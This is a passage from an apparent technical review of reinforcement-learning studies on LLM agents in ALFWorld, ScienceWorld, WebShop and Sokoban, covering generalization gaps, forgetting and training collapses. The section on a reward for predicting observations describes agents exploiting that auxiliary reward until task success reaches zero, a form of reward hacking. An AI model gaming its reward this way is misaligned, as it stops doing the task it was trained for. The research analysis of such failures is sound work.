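None of these ALFWorld experiments shows success on the game's own validation sets falling steadily while training success rises. Such declines are better documented in environments other than the one used for training. They could also occur on ALFWorld but go unreported, since a single score from the end of a run would not show an earlier peak.

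### Does penalizing repetition help in new rooms?

In Dupty and colleagues' comparison, the PPO agent with the penalty led the GiGPO agent by 6.2 points in known rooms and by 11.7 points in new ones. Much of the difference comes from how the agents search. In new rooms, the GiGPO agent visited an average of 4.2 different places per episode and found the target object in 88.3% of episodes, while the penalized agent visited 5.8 and found it in 97.7%. When the GiGPO agent failed, 67% of its steps produced an observation it had already seen, compared with 25% of the penalized agent's.

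Dupty and colleagues conclude that their agent generalizes markedly better. It clearly did better in new rooms, but the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the two agents also learned by different algorithms. The results are less favorable for the two PPO agents that differ only in the penalty. After 100 training steps, the agent without the penalty scored 39.1% in known rooms and 34.4% in new ones, a drop of 4.7 points. The agent with it scored 57.8% and 52.3%, a drop of 5.5 points. At that stage, the penalty had raised success by 18.7 points in known rooms and 17.9 in new ones, but it hadn't reduced the drop between them.

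The GiGPO agent's drop is also uncertain. It was measured on one checkpoint with 128 episodes per split, and is about one and a half standard errors. The change varied by task. Success fell from 100% to 73.7% on Heat & Place but rose from 81.2% to 87.0% on Cool & Place.

### A wider gap in ScienceWorld

Lei and colleagues found larger gaps in ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory, where they tested agents on 400 tasks each from the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets. All the agents below started from Qwen3-4B. Some also went through Lei and colleagues' method, State2State, which uses no human-written tasks. A program explores the environment at random, and the agent then practices reaching the states the program found.

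| Training | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.0% | 44.8% | 3.3 |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 48.3% | 2.8 |
| GiGPO | 60.3% | 49.3% | 11.0 |
| Supervised, then RL | 65.0% | 51.8% | 13.3 |
| State2State, then supervised, then RL | 60.8% | 60.3% | 0.5 |
| Supervised, then State2State, then RL | 70.8% | 61.0% | 9.8 |

GiGPO beats GRPO by 9.3 points on in-distribution tasks but by only 1 point on out-of-distribution tasks. Similarly, adding reinforcement learning to the supervised agent raised its score by 17 points on in-distribution tasks and 7 points on out-of-distribution tasks. Someone who saw only the in-distribution scores would overestimate how much the agents had learned from the extra training.

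The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores also depends on how hard each set of tasks is. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored higher on the out-of-distribution tasks (34.5%) than on the in-distribution ones (28.5%). After GRPO, it scored 48.3% on the out-of-distribution tasks and 56.0% on the in-distribution ones. Its relative performance therefore changed by more than the final gap of nearly 8 points.

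Using State2State before supervised training reduced the gap most, but using it afterwards gave the highest score on both sets. The agent with the 0.5-point gap has such a small gap partly because its in-distribution score is lower, so a small gap does not necessarily mean good performance on new tasks.

### New task types, and a misleading loss curve

ALFWorld games can differ in task type as well as in room. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Their prompt listed the general forms of action, such as "go to (receptacle)", but not the specific actions allowed at each step. Qwen2.5-7B trained on all six task types solved 94.1% of the games in new rooms. They then trained several models on only three types (Pick & Place, Examine in Light and Clean & Place) and tested them on all six in new rooms.

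| Model | Trained types: before | Trained types: after | Held-out types: before | Held-out types: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 8.2% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6% | 86.3% | 23.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 6.9% | 98.6% | 3.3% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 1.4% | 61.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

After training on three game types, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51 points higher on those types but solved one fewer of the 61 games from the other types. Ministral and the long-context version of Qwen learned something that transferred to the other types, but far less than their scores on the trained types suggest. A validation set drawn only from the three trained types would not have shown this gap.

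Ferraz and colleagues' agents did much better when the prompt included two recorded episodes of similar tasks, during both training and testing. Their success rate on the held-out types ranged from 73.8% to 91.8%. But the records available at test time included solutions to tasks of the held-out types, so the agents no longer had to work out the new procedure on their own.

In another experiment, Ferraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same three task types for 50 epochs and tracked its validation loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each piece of text in a recorded expert action. A lower loss means closer agreement with the expert. The loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, which normally indicates overfitting. Yet success in new rooms often kept improving, on both the trained and the held-out task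 types. In several settings the best results came near the end of the run, although some late checkpoints dropped sharply. The pattern was similar in ScienceWorld.

A likely reason is that the loss is very high where the model confidently disagrees with the expert, even if the disagreement is harmless. In an invented example with ten expert actions, each treated as a single unit, an early checkpoint gives probability 0.6 to seven of them and 0.3 to the other three, where another action is slightly more probable. Its average loss is 0.72. A later checkpoint gives 0.99 to nine of the actions and 0.0001 to the tenth, opening the cabinet, because it strongly favors starting with the drawer. Its average loss is higher, at 0.93, although its most probable action now matches the expert's in nine cases instead of seven. If the agent finds the object in the drawer, it also wins the game. Because loss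 and success can rise together in this way, Ferraz and colleagues stopped using validation loss to decide when to end training.

### Crashes caused by the update rule

A shortcut earns reward in training, so it can't by itself explain a collapse in training success. Such collapses have other causes, including the rule that limits how far each update can move the model.

*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several of these rules on ALFWorld, starting from a Qwen3-4B model that had already received supervised training. With GRPO's clipping, a bad output stops influencing the update once its probability has fallen past a set limit. Two variants, SAPO and CISPO, let such outputs keep influencing it. Both improved faster than GRPO at first, but around step 130 their updates became extremely large, the models drifted far from their starting point, and the share of responses in a valid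 format fell sharply. SAPO ended with 25.2% success and CISPO with 54.4%, compared with 62.4% for GRPO.

Wang and colleagues traced the crash mainly to responses that had a negative advantage and had already become less likely. Leaving these responses out of the update raised success to 76.9% for SAPO and 78.9% for CISPO. A stronger penalty on drift worked less well, raising SAPO to 48.1% but lowering CISPO to 38.5%. The tasks and the reward stayed the same, so the update rule explains the crash much better than anything the agents had learned about ALFWorld.

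### Malformed tool calls

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, studied a collapse in performance on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model answers requests by calling software tools. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score fell from 3.5% to zero when it was trained with GRPO. The model writes special control tokens to mark where a tool call begins and where its turn ends. During training, the probability of these tokens rose abruptly and they began to appear in the wrong places. By the end, the model mostly opened a tool call and ended its turn without writing anything in the call.

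The model could still use tools after reinforcement learning. Hao and colleagues tested it on ACEBench, a second benchmark with unfamiliar tools, in two formats. In the format used for training, its score fell from 31.6% before reinforcement learning to zero. In ACEBench's own format, its score fell only from 26.0% to 24.8%. The model could handle only simpler requests, since it scored zero on ACEBench's multi-turn tasks in that format both before and after training.

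This is almost the reverse of shortcut learning, because the model fails under the conditions it trained on and recovers when they change. Supervised training beforehand prevented the crash in this model but not in Qwen3-1.7B. Alternating supervised and reinforcement learning gave both models final scores between 19.5% and 25.8%. It also made the smaller model more dependent on the training format, and that model's score in ACEBench's own format fell to 12.0% or lower.

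### A reward for predicting observations

The other crash occurred on ALFWorld. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave Qwen3 agents a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. At every step, the agent predicted where it would be, whether it would see any objects and whether the receptacle would be open. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. If Φₜ is the score at step *t*, the extra reward is

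$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel, so the extra reward adds up to λ times the change from the first score to the last. This total can never exceed 0.1, while completing the task earns 10, so it looks too small to distract the agent.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this protection. Wang's implementation pools the rewards of all steps from four episodes of the same game, up to 200 steps in total. If all four episodes fail, no step has earned the success reward, and differences in the prediction reward can make up most of the variation. Writing *x* for the change in prediction score at a step, the advantage is then approximately

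$$\frac{\lambda x-\lambda\bar{x}}{\lambda\sigma_x}=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

The factor λ drops out, so shrinking the extra reward doesn't weaken its influence as long as it still dominates the variation. Without this reward, the agent would learn almost nothing from a group of failed episodes. With it, Wang measured advantages of magnitude 7 to 9, compared with 2.65 for a single success among eight episodes.

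At 4 and 8 billion parameters, task success rose at first, then fell to zero as prediction accuracy approached 100%. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, a philosophical puzzle for theories that the mind works by predicting its own input. Under such theories, an agent that only minimizes surprise should shut itself in a dark room where nothing happens. Three runs with λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents without the prediction reward. The small penalty for invalid actions cannot explain the collapse, because the agents without the prediction reward had the same penalty and never collapsed.

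Rewarding prediction isn't always harmful. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* reported a large gain on ALFWorld from broadly similar training, and Wang's explanation applies to a reward that keeps varying within groups of failed episodes. Wang also taught the same predictions as a supervised side task, without a reward. The 4-billion-parameter agent didn't collapse and reached 68.6% in one run. Agents that had to reproduce meaningless or shuffled text instead averaged 78.8%, so their improvement didn't come from knowing what would happen next.

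The crash caused by the prediction reward is the closest of these to shortcut learning, because the agent found an unintended way to earn part of its reward. But its task success was also zero in training, so the training curve would not have made the agent look competent.

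## Training on one environment and losing success in others

Measuring how training on ALFWorld affects an agent's other abilities requires tests outside ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues ran cross-domain tests on agents they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Success fell in most of the environments that an agent had not trained on, although *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found mostly small gains in a similar experiment.

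### Four environments and two starting points

Besides ALFWorld, the environments were WebShop, Sokoban and ScienceWorld. A typical WebShop request is for a small shirt that costs less than $30. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box to a target without getting it stuck. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent has to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, then put the substance in a blue or orange box depending on the result.

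Training can reduce success in an environment only if the starting model already solves some tasks there. Llama solved almost no tasks in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting checkpoints.

- **V1** had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, which raised its success there to 34.4%. It still failed nearly every ScienceWorld task.
- **V2** had 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, mostly on expert solutions to ScienceWorld tasks. The rest of the data were ALFWorld and WebShop episodes that V1 had played, including its failures. The ratio of ScienceWorld to ALFWorld to WebShop examples was 19:3:1, and there were none from Sokoban.

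They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 150 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task. They ran every experiment with three random seeds and averaged success over the last four saved checkpoints, from steps 105 to 150. The ALFWorld tests used games in new rooms.

The table shows success rates in percent. Rates in italics are for the training environment and equal the starting rate plus the reported gain.

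| Start | Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | no further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| V1 | ALFWorld | *73.0* | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| V1 | WebShop | 10.8 | *58.0* | 12.8 | – |
| V1 | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | *48.5* | – |
| V2 | no further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| V2 | ALFWorld | *82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| V2 | WebShop | 17.0 | *67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
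| V2 | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | *49.8* | 13.0 |
| V2 | ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | *38.2* |

Training V1 on ALFWorld raised its success rate there by 47.2 points. Its success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.2% on WebShop and rose from 12.5% to 14.0% on Sokoban. When training began from V2, all twelve success rates in the other environments fell, by 1.9 to 8.0 points.

Every starting rate is a multiple of 1/128, rounded to one decimal place, so each probably comes from a single test on 128 episodes. The standard error would then be about 3 points for a rate of 12.5% and 4 points for a rate of 34.4%. The small rise on Sokoban could easily be noise, but the fall on WebShop is far too large to be. The twelve falls from V2 are weaker evidence than they look, because each starting rate is used in three comparisons, and a starting test that scored high by chance would make all three look like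 losses.

### How much of the loss is forgetting?

V1 had trained on WebShop for only 20 steps before it began training on another environment. Its WebShop success rate fell to 15.2% after ALFWorld training and to 15.0% after Sokoban training. V1's WebShop skill was probably still so fragile that further training on almost anything would have weakened it, since a bad habit specific to ALFWorld wouldn't explain the similar drop after Sokoban.

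However, forgetting recent training can't explain every loss. Liu and colleagues had not trained V1 on ALFWorld, but it solved 25.8% of the games there. Training it on WebShop reduced this to 10.8%.

In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Sokoban for 200 steps. Their model had no such preparation on WebShop, and its success in the other environments hardly changed, going from 30.2% to 31.5% on ALFWorld and from 18.8% to 20.4% on WebShop. This fits the forgetting explanation, but Liu and colleagues also used a different model and a different version of Sokoban.

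Supervised fine-tuning also causes forgetting, and *RL's Razor* (2025) found that it causes more than reinforcement learning does. The amount of forgetting rose with the KL divergence on the new task, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and losses on other tasks was only moderate, at 0.52. GRPO's drift penalty limits this divergence, but at the weight of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used, it did not prevent the losses.

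### Text length and planning as explanations

Liu and colleagues investigated why training on some environments reduces success in others more than training on others does. For each test environment, they ranked the training environments by the success rate of the resulting agents, treating differences below half a point as ties. They then added up each training environment's ranks, so a low total means its agents did comparatively well elsewhere.

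They propose that two properties of the training environment matter:

- State information richness is the amount of information that the agent has to process at each step. They measured it as the average number of characters in a state.
- Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions. They measured it as the average length of an episode, counting every failed episode as 50 steps.

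They took both measurements from 128 episodes per environment, played by V2.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per episode | Rank total from V1 | Rank total from V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | – | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 2 | 8 |

ScienceWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both state length and the amount of planning required. WebShop has long pages but needs little planning, since the agent mostly checks one product after another. ALFWorld needs more planning, but its states are only about half as long as those in the other environments. Liu and colleagues argue that an ALFWorld agent therefore gets too little practice at picking out what matters from a long text.

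ALFWorld ties with WebShop for last place when the totals from both checkpoints are added. This low position depends entirely on the agents trained from V2, among which ALFWorld is last. Among the agents trained from V1, it ties with Sokoban for first.

Liu and colleagues also concluded from the rankings that realism and similar wording are not the main factors. ALFWorld resembles ScienceWorld much more closely than Sokoban does, yet the V2 agent solved 10.0% of ScienceWorld tasks after training on ALFWorld and 13.0% after training on Sokoban. It solved 18.0% before either training, so Sokoban only did less harm, although their abstract describes the result as stronger generalization from Sokoban. The action lists may have contributed to the difference, because ALFWorld's list contains complete commands that an agent can copy, while ScienceWorld's contains general forms such as "pick up OBJ"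 and a separate list of objects.

Both measurements are crude. If V2 fails on about 86% of Sokoban puzzles, as its starting rate suggests, those failures contribute 43 of the 44.0 steps in the planning score. The score therefore mainly reflects how often the starting model fails, which can happen for reasons other than difficult planning.

The character count has a similar problem, because Liu and colleagues' sample Sokoban state is the complete prompt, including the game's unchanging rules. The board description lists 23 walls, a box, a target and the player in about 390 characters, and it appears twice, for the previous and current steps. If the average of 3,114 characters comes from complete prompts like this, most of that text does not describe the current board.

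*Thinking by Doing* (2025) offers some outside support for the role of planning. It trained models on Sokoban, a maze and a taxi game, and the Sokoban model did best on most general benchmarks, including difficult mathematics and science questions. The maze and the taxi game are less demanding of reasoning. These benchmarks are not agent environments, so the result bears only indirectly on Liu and colleagues' question.

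The effect of a training environment also depends on the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen model on three puzzle games using GRPO and two related methods, GSPO and DAPO. Before training, it solved 30.2% of ALFWorld games. After training, its success rate on ALFWorld was as follows:

| Method | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Minesweeper | Trained on Rush Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
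| GRPO | 31.5% | 22.3% | 27.9% |
| GSPO | 34.2% | 22.0% | 40.0% |
| DAPO | 37.3% | 35.2% | 18.6% |

Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way, was the best preparation for ALFWorld with GSPO and the worst with DAPO. Liu and colleagues ranked their environments using only GRPO, so their ranking may not hold for other training methods. They call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive", which seems right given that they had four environments and two proposed causes.

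### Do agents that learn more also lose more?

A simpler explanation is that agents that learn more in training lose more success in other environments. Among the agents that started from V2, the one trained on ALFWorld gained the most in its own environment and ranked worst, while the one trained on ScienceWorld gained the least and ranked best. Liu and colleagues tested this by training for longer on Sokoban and ScienceWorld.

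| Training environment, from V2 | Training steps | Gain there, in points | Average loss in the other three, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 150 | 60.6 | 6.7 |
| WebShop | 150 | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| Sokoban | 150 | 35.7 | 3.7 |
| Sokoban | 300 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 150 | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 240 | 41.8 | 4.0 |

After 300 steps, the Sokoban agent had gained more success in its training environment than the ALFWorld agent had in its own, but it had lost less in other environments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain in training doesn't by itself determine the loss. However, the loss grew with longer training in both environments and nearly doubled for ScienceWorld, so learning more, or just making more updates, probably accounts for part of it.

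The longer run also removed the Sokoban agent's advantage on ScienceWorld. Its success there fell from 13.0% to 9.7%, slightly below the 10.0% of the agent trained on ALFWorld for 150 steps. The Sokoban agent still led on WebShop, with 36.9% against 30.5%.

Wang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against a simple trade-off between success in the trained game and success in other environments. GRPO training on Minesweeper raised success in that game by 5.2 percentage points, from 4.5% to 9.7%, but lowered success by 7.9 points on ALFWorld and 4.8 on WebShop. Training on Rush Hour raised success in that game by 52.7 points and lowered success by only 2.3 points on ALFWorld and 0.8 on WebShop.

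### Adding irrelevant text to observations

Lengthening observations is easier than changing how much planning a task needs, which usually means changing the task itself. Liu and colleagues therefore added irrelevant text to the observations during training and left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. In ALFWorld, a program inserted sentences about objects that don't exist in the game, such as a cracked mug or a greasy pan near the sink. In WebShop, it added advertisements, unsuitable products and trivial product details. In Sokoban, it described things like broken crates at unreachable positions outside the grid.

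They summarize the effect as the relative change in total success across the other environments:

$$\Delta_{\text{OOD}}=\frac{\sum_e \big(G_{\text{with}}(e)-G_{\text{without}}(e)\big)}{\sum_e G_{\text{without}}(e)}\times 100\%$$

Here *G* is the success rate in environment *e* after training with or without the added text. For the V1 agent trained on ALFWorld, the success rates sum to 29.2 (15.2 + 14.0) without the added text and 35.0 (23.8 + 11.2) with it. The improvement is 5.8/29.2, or 19.9%, but Liu and colleagues report 32.6%.

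| Start | Trained on | Success elsewhere, without → with added text | Reported change | Change by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | ALFWorld | WebShop 15.2 → 23.8, Sokoban 14.0 → 11.2 | +32.6% | +19.9% |
| V1 | WebShop | ALFWorld 10.8 → 17.8, Sokoban 12.8 → 11.0 | +35.5% | +22.0% |
| V1 | Sokoban | ALFWorld 20.5 → 21.2, WebShop 15.0 → 24.8 | +42.5% | +29.6% |
| V2 | ALFWorld | WebShop 30.5 → 30.3, Sokoban 9.8 → 11.0, ScienceWorld 10.0 → 12.5 | +7.0% | +7.0% |
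| V2 | WebShop | ALFWorld 17.0 → 25.8, Sokoban 9.0 → 11.8, ScienceWorld 13.8 → 15.5 | +33.4% | +33.4% |
| V2 | Sokoban | ALFWorld 20.0 → 20.8, WebShop 34.0 → 37.0, ScienceWorld 13.0 → 13.0 | +5.7% | +5.7% |

The three V2 figures match the formula, but all three V1 figures are too high. The success rates still improved in 11 of 15 comparisons, with an average change of 2.8 points. Reductions in the training environment were small. The largest was for the V2 agent trained on ALFWorld, whose gain fell from 60.6 to 56.6 points.

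In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the agent still did worse than its starting checkpoint. The exception is the V2 agent trained on WebShop, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8% on ALFWorld. The added text mostly made the losses smaller and rarely produced a new ability.

Liu and colleagues see these results as causal evidence for the role of state information richness. The results are good evidence that the added text helps, but the amounts added don't fit the richness explanation well. ALFWorld agents that started from V1 saw about 25 extra sentences at every step, which lengthens an average state by roughly three quarters, assuming four characters per token. The WebShop settings added only one trivial detail and one advertisement to each product page, and at most a few entries to the search results. But WebShop agents improved slightly more than ALFWorld agents when both started from V1, and much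 more when both started from V2. If the quantity of information were the main cause, ALFWorld agents should have improved more. The random variation in the text may matter more than its length, because it makes exact wording a less reliable guide to the right action.

The treatment also differed between the two checkpoints. Liu and colleagues write that they added text to each episode with 50% probability, but their list of settings gives 100% for every V1 agent. The results from V1 and V2 therefore can't show which checkpoint benefits more.

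In ALFWorld, the invented objects could even strengthen a shortcut, teaching the agent to rely on the action list instead of the observation whenever the two disagree. The objects include mugs, knives and other things that tasks often ask for, but the agent can't pick them up, and the method as described doesn't add them to the list. Success rates alone wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because the list is always accurate in these tests.

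### Supervised training beforehand

Comparing V1 and V2 also gives some idea of how supervised training affects later forgetting. The table shows the change in success relative to each starting checkpoint.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test environment in V2's supervised data? | Change from V1 | Change from V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | yes | −56.4% | −11.2% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | yes | −20.5% | −8.7% |
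| ALFWorld | WebShop | yes | −55.8% | −20.4% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | yes | −58.1% | −22.4% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | no | +12.0% | −30.5% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | no | +2.4% | −36.2% |

V2's success fell much less than V1's in the environments that its supervised data covered. Only one example in 23 came from WebShop, and those examples included failed episodes, so a small amount of ordinary practice may be enough to help a model retain a skill better. On Sokoban, which the data didn't cover, V2's success fell more than V1's.

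The percentage losses for training on ALFWorld and testing on WebShop are based on the success rates in the main results, 15.2% and 30.5%. Liu and colleagues give different rates when they compare the two checkpoints, 10.8% and 17.8%, which would mean losses of 68.6% and 53.5%. The main results are more likely to be right, because Liu and colleagues rank ALFWorld and Sokoban as tied on WebShop among the V1 agents, which fits rates of 15.2% and 15.0% but not 10.8% and 15.0%. Both of the conflicting numbers also appear in the main results for transfer from WebShop to ALFWorld, so this looks like a copying error. Correcting it makes the benefit of supervised training larger.

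The evidence of harm is weaker. Sokoban was the only environment missing from the supervised data, and before reinforcement learning V2 was no worse at it than V1 (V1 solved 12.5% of the puzzles and V2 solved 14.1%). After reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, agents that started from V1 solved 14.0% and those that started from V2 solved 9.8%. After training on WebShop, the rates were 12.8% and 9.0%. Liu and colleagues recommend using the broadest possible mix of supervised data when the eventual use is unknown. Their results are consistent with this advice, but they didn't test it by training a checkpoint on a broader mix.

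### Turning off step-by-step thinking

In all these experiments, the agent had to write out its reasoning before each action. Liu and colleagues repeated the training without this requirement. Writing out the reasoning didn't improve success in the training environment, but agents trained without it did much worse in other environments.

The size of the effect is unclear because Liu and colleagues report some declines of more than 200%, and a success rate can't fall by more than 100%. They may have divided the drop by the lower rate instead of the higher one. For example, a fall from 15% to 5% is a decline of 67%, but dividing by the lower rate gives 200%.

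They also turned thinking off in both training and testing. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may do better when it can reason about what it sees, regardless of what it learned in training. To separate the effect of thinking during training from its effect during testing, they would have had to train agents with thinking and test them without it, and vice versa.

An agent can write out its reasoning and still misunderstand its situation. In a sample Sokoban step from Liu and colleagues, the box is directly above the player, but the reasoning ends with a move to the right, where there is a wall. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that as training continues, agents become less likely to change their action in response to their reasoning.

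## Small gains elsewhere, and agents tied to their interface

Liu and colleagues' agents succeeded less often in most of the environments they had not trained on. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, by Xi, Guo and colleagues, describes a similar experiment in which most scores rose slightly. Both experiments used GRPO, ALFWorld and WebShop, so something else must explain the difference. One possible explanation is the agent's interface, which includes the wording of the prompt, the names of the actions and any list of permitted actions.

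### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine, TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items, and BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow ball". Reported scores are averages over eight attempts at each test task. An attempt earns 1 or 0 in ALFWorld, SearchQA and TextCraft, but can earn partial credit in WebShop and BabyAI.

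They first split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, based on how well the 7B model did on them before training. The table shows the 7B agents' scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Trained on easy, then hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 77.5 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 64.0 |
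| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 92.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 82.9 |

In ALFWorld, training on easy games raised the score on hard games by 68.3 points, nearly as much as training on the hard games (73.2 points). This is strong transfer, but reusing action templates could also explain it.

Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, which they say gives the best results in most cases. This approach had the highest score on all tasks in five of the ten combinations of model and environment. Training on hard tasks alone was better for the 7B model in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

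### Transfer to other environments

The main experiment trained each agent on one environment and tested it on all five. Scores in italics are for the training environment.

| Model | Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | no RL | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 | |
| 3B | WebShop | *87.9* | 25.8 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 70.9 | +6.3 |
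| 3B | SearchQA | 23.0 | *41.8* | 22.8 | 12.1 | 65.7 | +4.7 |
| 3B | TextCraft | 14.5 | 22.2 | *73.9* | 11.0 | 63.7 | −0.7 |
| 3B | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 23.5 | 24.9 | *91.8* | 64.7 | +4.9 |
| 3B | BabyAI | 28.4 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 4.5 | *86.6* | +1.4 |
| 7B | no RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| 7B | WebShop | *86.5* | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| 7B | SearchQA | 47.1 | *46.1* | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
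| 7B | TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | *80.9* | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| 7B | ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | *92.0* | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| 7B | BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | *88.8* | −3.2 |

Training on ALFWorld raised the 3B model's score there by 78.6 points and the 7B model's by 65.4. Their average gains in the other four environments were 4.9 and 3.1 points, respectively. Across all the agents, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 12 fell.

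For the 7B model, these gains come largely from BabyAI, where all four agents trained in other environments improved, by 5.9 to 13.3 points. Without BabyAI, the 7B agents' average gain in environments they had not trained on falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. On ALFWorld, the four 7B agents trained in other environments did slightly worse on average than the untrained model. Xi and colleagues attribute this to ALFWorld's strict command checking and its uninformative "Nothing happens." reply. They report no repeated training runs, so a change of one or two points for one agent in one environment is weak evidence of a real effect.

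Some of the larger gains may come from skills that both environments require. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, and both environments require the agent to search. In a sample WebShop episode, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the search bar and chose an item from the wrong category. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and bought the right item.

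The ALFWorld agent didn't acquire this skill. In a sample SearchQA episode, it kept sending almost identical queries, got the same results and failed. The agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific and recovered. The ALFWorld agent's loop may not come from its training, although Dupty and colleagues also saw an agent repeat failed actions in ALFWorld. In this example, Xi and colleagues compared the ALFWorld agent only with the SearchQA agent, and the untrained model may have looped as well. The 7B model's SearchQA score fell by just 1.6 points after ALFWorld training, so the training probably didn't create a widespread habit of looping.

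Their broader analysis of failures has the same limitation. They had GPT-5-mini sort failed episodes into eight types of error. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten results made up 4.3% of errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of errors by agents trained elsewhere. Agents trained elsewhere may simply have kept a weakness that WebShop training removes.

### Training on several environments in turn

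Xi and colleagues then trained each 7B agent further on a second environment. The table shows how well each agent still performed in the first.

| First environment | Score before second training | After WebShop | After SearchQA | After TextCraft | After ALFWorld | After BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | – | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 46.2 | – | 46.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
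| TextCraft | 80.9 | 77.0 | 71.6 | – | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | – | 85.6 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 89.3 | – |

The average loss was 2 points, which supports the paper's conclusion that agents forget little. TextCraft is the main exception, with losses of 3.9 to 9.3 points. ALFWorld success also fell by 6.4 points after BabyAI training.

Their claim that agents trained in two stages match or exceed agents trained on the second environment alone is weaker. The two-stage agent scored higher on the second environment in only 5 of 20 cases. The worst result was 75.6 on BabyAI, after training on ALFWorld and then BabyAI, compared with 88.8 after training on BabyAI alone.

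Performance was less reliable in environments that neither training stage included. The agent trained on ALFWorld and then WebShop scored 49.7 on BabyAI, well below the untrained model's 67.0, although ALFWorld training alone had raised the score to 72.9. Training order also mattered. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to BabyAI being the easier environment to start with.

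They also trained agents on all five environments, either one after another or mixed together. Both approaches gave similar final results, although the agents trained in sequence forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA during training. Mixing is therefore a reasonable default when a developer knows which environments an agent will need, but these results don't show how the agent would do in a sixth.

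### Why did one experiment find losses and the other gains?

The two studies' results differ most for agents trained on WebShop and tested on ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues' first checkpoint, V1, fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. Xi and colleagues' 7B model fell only from 26.6% to 24.1%, and their 3B model gained 9.9 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

| | Liu and colleagues | Xi and colleagues |
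|---|---|---|
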